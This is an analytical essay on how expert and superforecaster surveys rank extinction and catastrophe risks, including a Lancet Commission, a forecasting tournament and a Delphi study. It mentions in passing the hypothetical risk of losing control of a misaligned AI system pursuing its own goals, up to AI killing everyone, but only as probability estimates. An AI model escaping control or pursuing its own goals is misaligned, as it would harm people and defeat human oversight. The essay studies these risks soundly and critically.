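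The case for putting nuclear war in the top tier depends more on famine than on explosions, because smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests in countries far from the fighting. Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, quotes the Commission's count of 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. These incidents show that a war could start by mistake, but not that it would kill everyone.

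The Commission's category of "malicious AI" includes the risk that people will use AI to design a plague, bring down governments or wreck the financial system. It also includes losing control of an AI system with its own goals, so the category covers much more than misuse.

There is no historical record of extinction, so the Commission turned to expert opinion and superforecasters. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traced the Commission's figures to the 2022 tournament. The Commission puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4% according to superforecasters and 3% according to AI experts. These are the tournament's medians, one of them rounded. The Commission's verdict on AI therefore adds a prominent medical journal's endorsement but little new evidence about the probability.

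The Commission ranked natural pandemics below AI, but it did not judge disease in general to be less dangerous than AI. Few people had claimed that a natural disease would wipe out humanity. A pathogen made with AI's help would fall in the top tier, as an AI risk. A pathogen that a government engineered without AI, as the Soviet Union tried to do, seems to fit in neither tier.

The Commission also measured each threat in years of healthy life lost to illness, disability and early death. According to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, it compared a plausible best future with a plausible worst one and counted the difference between 2025 and 2100. Covid-19 cost about 500 million such years. Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026) gives some of the results:

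| Threat | Healthy years that action could save by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 billion |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 billion |
| Income inequality | 13.8 billion |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 billion |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 billion |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion |

Measured in healthy years, obesity is more than twice as bad as malicious AI. This is consistent with the tiers, because the Commission chose the top tier by the worst that could happen, while the healthy-years measure also reflects how likely it is. Obesity is already harming hundreds of millions of people, whereas an AI catastrophe will probably not happen.

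The figure for AI could depend heavily on the choice of forecasters. Suppose, as a rough calculation, that extinction would deprive 8 billion people of an average of 40 healthy years each, or 320 billion years in total. Removing a 3% chance of extinction would save 9.6 billion years, close to the Commission's figure. Removing a 0.4% chance would save only 1.3 billion, less than the Commission's figure for climate change. The Commission's model is more elaborate, but any estimate that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss is similarly sensitive to the probability used.

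The Commission seems to have been aware of this. Cribb reports that it called its conclusion about the probability of nuclear and AI catastrophes "tenuous". CSIS's summary of an interview with the Commission's co-chair, *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, describes malicious AI as a "wildcard".

### AI risks ranked against one another

The last of the five exercises covers AI alone. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts considered 24 AI risks. Each expert rated the severity only of risks in their own area.

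The experts put the chance of a catastrophe by late 2030 at 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% from weapons and cyberattacks, if companies and governments took no new precautions. Either figure could be several percentage points too high or too low as an estimate of expert opinion, so the gap is too small to show which risk the experts thought more likely. Both estimates fell to 12% in a scenario with cost-effective precautions. When all the experts named their three greatest concerns, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk.

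The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues the wrong goals, at about 17% over five years without new precautions. They therefore considered misuse slightly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The category of dangerous capabilities does not help compare the two risks, because it includes harm from misuse, misalignment and accidents.

The Delphi study put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 21%, while the tournament's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%. The gap is probably mainly due to their different definitions of catastrophe. In the Delphi study it could mean more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democracy. In the tournament it meant the deaths of more than 10% of humanity. A computer worm that shut down factories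 for a month might count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study even if it killed no one.

The weapons category also combines biological weapons with chemical and nuclear ones, autonomous weapons and malicious software, so an expert thinking mainly about hackers could have given the same 21% answer as one thinking mainly about epidemics. The study is good evidence that AI experts worry about weapons and cyberattacks, but it does not estimate the chance of an AI-made epidemic or make a comparison with biological risk in general.

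### Who gave the answers

Most people who answer questions about extinction already find the subject interesting. The tournament's organisers recruited experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement encourages people to do as much good as they can and has long treated AI and engineered pandemics as priorities. Williams expected the biology experts to be more worried about catastrophe than people at an ordinary health security conference.

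Self-selection continued after the tournament began, as participants dropped out. According to a comment beneath the institute's announcement, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters left. Nobody knows whether the experts who left were more or less worried than those who stayed.

With only seven biology experts, one person can change the median a lot. Suppose they had answered 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. The median is the fourth answer, 1%. If the person who said 10% had dropped out and another person who said 0.01% had stayed, the median would have been 0.1%. So the seven experts' median of 1.01% is weak evidence that specialists in general are more worried than superforecasters.

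The format of a question can affect estimates even more than the choice of people. In the institute's separate survey of the public, those who gave odds, such as one in a million, estimated the risk of extinction to be about a million times lower than those who gave percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller among the tournament's participants, because experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. That is likely, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change an estimate a thousandfold.

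Rankings are probably more reliable than the percentages. In the tournament, people who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for biology and nuclear war, which suggests that a general view of how fragile the world is affects all their answers. Doubling every figure would leave the order unchanged. A ranking should therefore be more trustworthy when one group judges all three dangers than when it combines AI experts' views of AI with biologists' views of disease.

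The five exercises are also not fully independent. Ord was a colleague of Sandberg and Bostrom. The Lancet Commission took its odds from the tournament. The Delphi study also cites the tournament, giving 3% as the chance of extinction from AI estimated by the tournament's "forecasters". That figure was the AI experts' median, which was about eight times the superforecasters' median.

The superforecasters thought AI much more likely than engineered pathogens to cause extinction, even though few of them had ties to effective altruism and they were generally sceptical of large risks. Their forecasts are the best evidence against the claim that the whole ranking comes from one circle of worried people.

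### Forecasts that nobody can score

Superforecasters built their reputation on short-run forecasts that people could check, but no one can check a forecast of extinction in the same way. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts with the outcome. If humanity is still here in 2100, someone who had thought the AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% equally likely to be right should become only slightly more confident in the superforecasters, moving from 50% to 50.7%, because both groups expected humanity to survive.

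The tournament included shorter-term questions partly to address this problem, and in 2025 the institute reviewed those whose deadlines had passed. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated progress in AI. For example, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%. The people with the most accurate short-term forecasts were no more or less worried about the long run than the others.

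The result weakens the superforecasters' claim to special insight into AI, and probably means their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI is out of date. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, which rose to 1% on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. They stopped forecasting in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and that assumption looks much more likely to hold now than it did then. Raising the estimate accordingly would put AI even further ahead of engineered pathogens, although AI may also have made pathogens more dangerous since 2022.

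The biological questions were a weaker test. Two that were due in 2024 concerned new mRNA vaccines and deaths from malaria, which someone could forecast perfectly while knowing little about engineered epidemics.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in Rodriguez and Harris' *#200* (2024), an 80,000 Hours interview, that researchers don't know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the true risks could be higher or lower than the tournament's figures. He still thinks the figures are worth having, because officials who debate these dangers already assume some probability, and it helps if they say what it is.

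Karger's team later brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views on AI. The worried group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. After 50 to 100 hours of work, much of it spent on each other's arguments, their estimates had hardly changed. They also looked for events before 2030 that might resolve the disagreement, but even the best one would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

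The two groups agreed on more than their estimates for 2100 suggest. Both saw a nearly 90% chance that AI would outperform people at almost all economically important mental work by 2100. The worried group saw a 40% chance that AI would cause a very bad outcome, such as extinction or the death of half of humanity, within the next thousand years, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. A sceptic could rank AI low among threats up to 2100 but near the top over a period a few centuries longer.

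Some people at AI companies now expect the danger much sooner. Anderson reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he sees a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. The tournament's AI experts put the chance at 3% for the rest of the century. Hubinger knows current systems far better than anyone could have in 2022, but he is one person, and people with striking opinions are more likely to publish them.

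### Where to count a pathogen made with AI

An epidemic that someone starts with AI's help is hard to classify in all five exercises. Participants in the tournament named biological weapons as one of the ways AI might kill everyone, so some presumably included such weapons in their figures for AI. Williams suggests that the biology experts may have been thinking of an AI system that releases a pathogen, which would put the same disaster in their figures for biology. The Lancet Commission counted AI-made weapons under AI. The Delphi study concedes in a footnote that an AI system that helps make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

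This choice can decide which danger comes first. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe this century is 0.5% from pathogens made without AI, 1.5% from pathogens made with its help, and 1.5% from AI by other means:

| Where the shared risk goes | Biology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Under biology | 2% | 1.5% |
| Under AI | 0.5% | 3% |
| Under both | 2% | 3% |

Biology ranks first only if the risk it shares with AI is counted as solely biological. Counting that risk under both would also give a total of 5%, when the true figure is about 3.5%.

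The overlap probably matters less for extinction than for smaller disasters. Many forecasters expect AI to have other ways of causing extinction, and an attacker who used AI only as an assistant would still face the natural limits on disease. But the tournament's figures can't confirm this, because nobody asked participants to estimate the risk from each route separately.

Future surveys could ask for the three figures separately so that readers can combine them to suit the decision they face. A government considering stricter checks on synthetic DNA should count AI-assisted pathogens under biology, and one considering limits on the release of AI models should count them under AI, because either measure would help to stop them.
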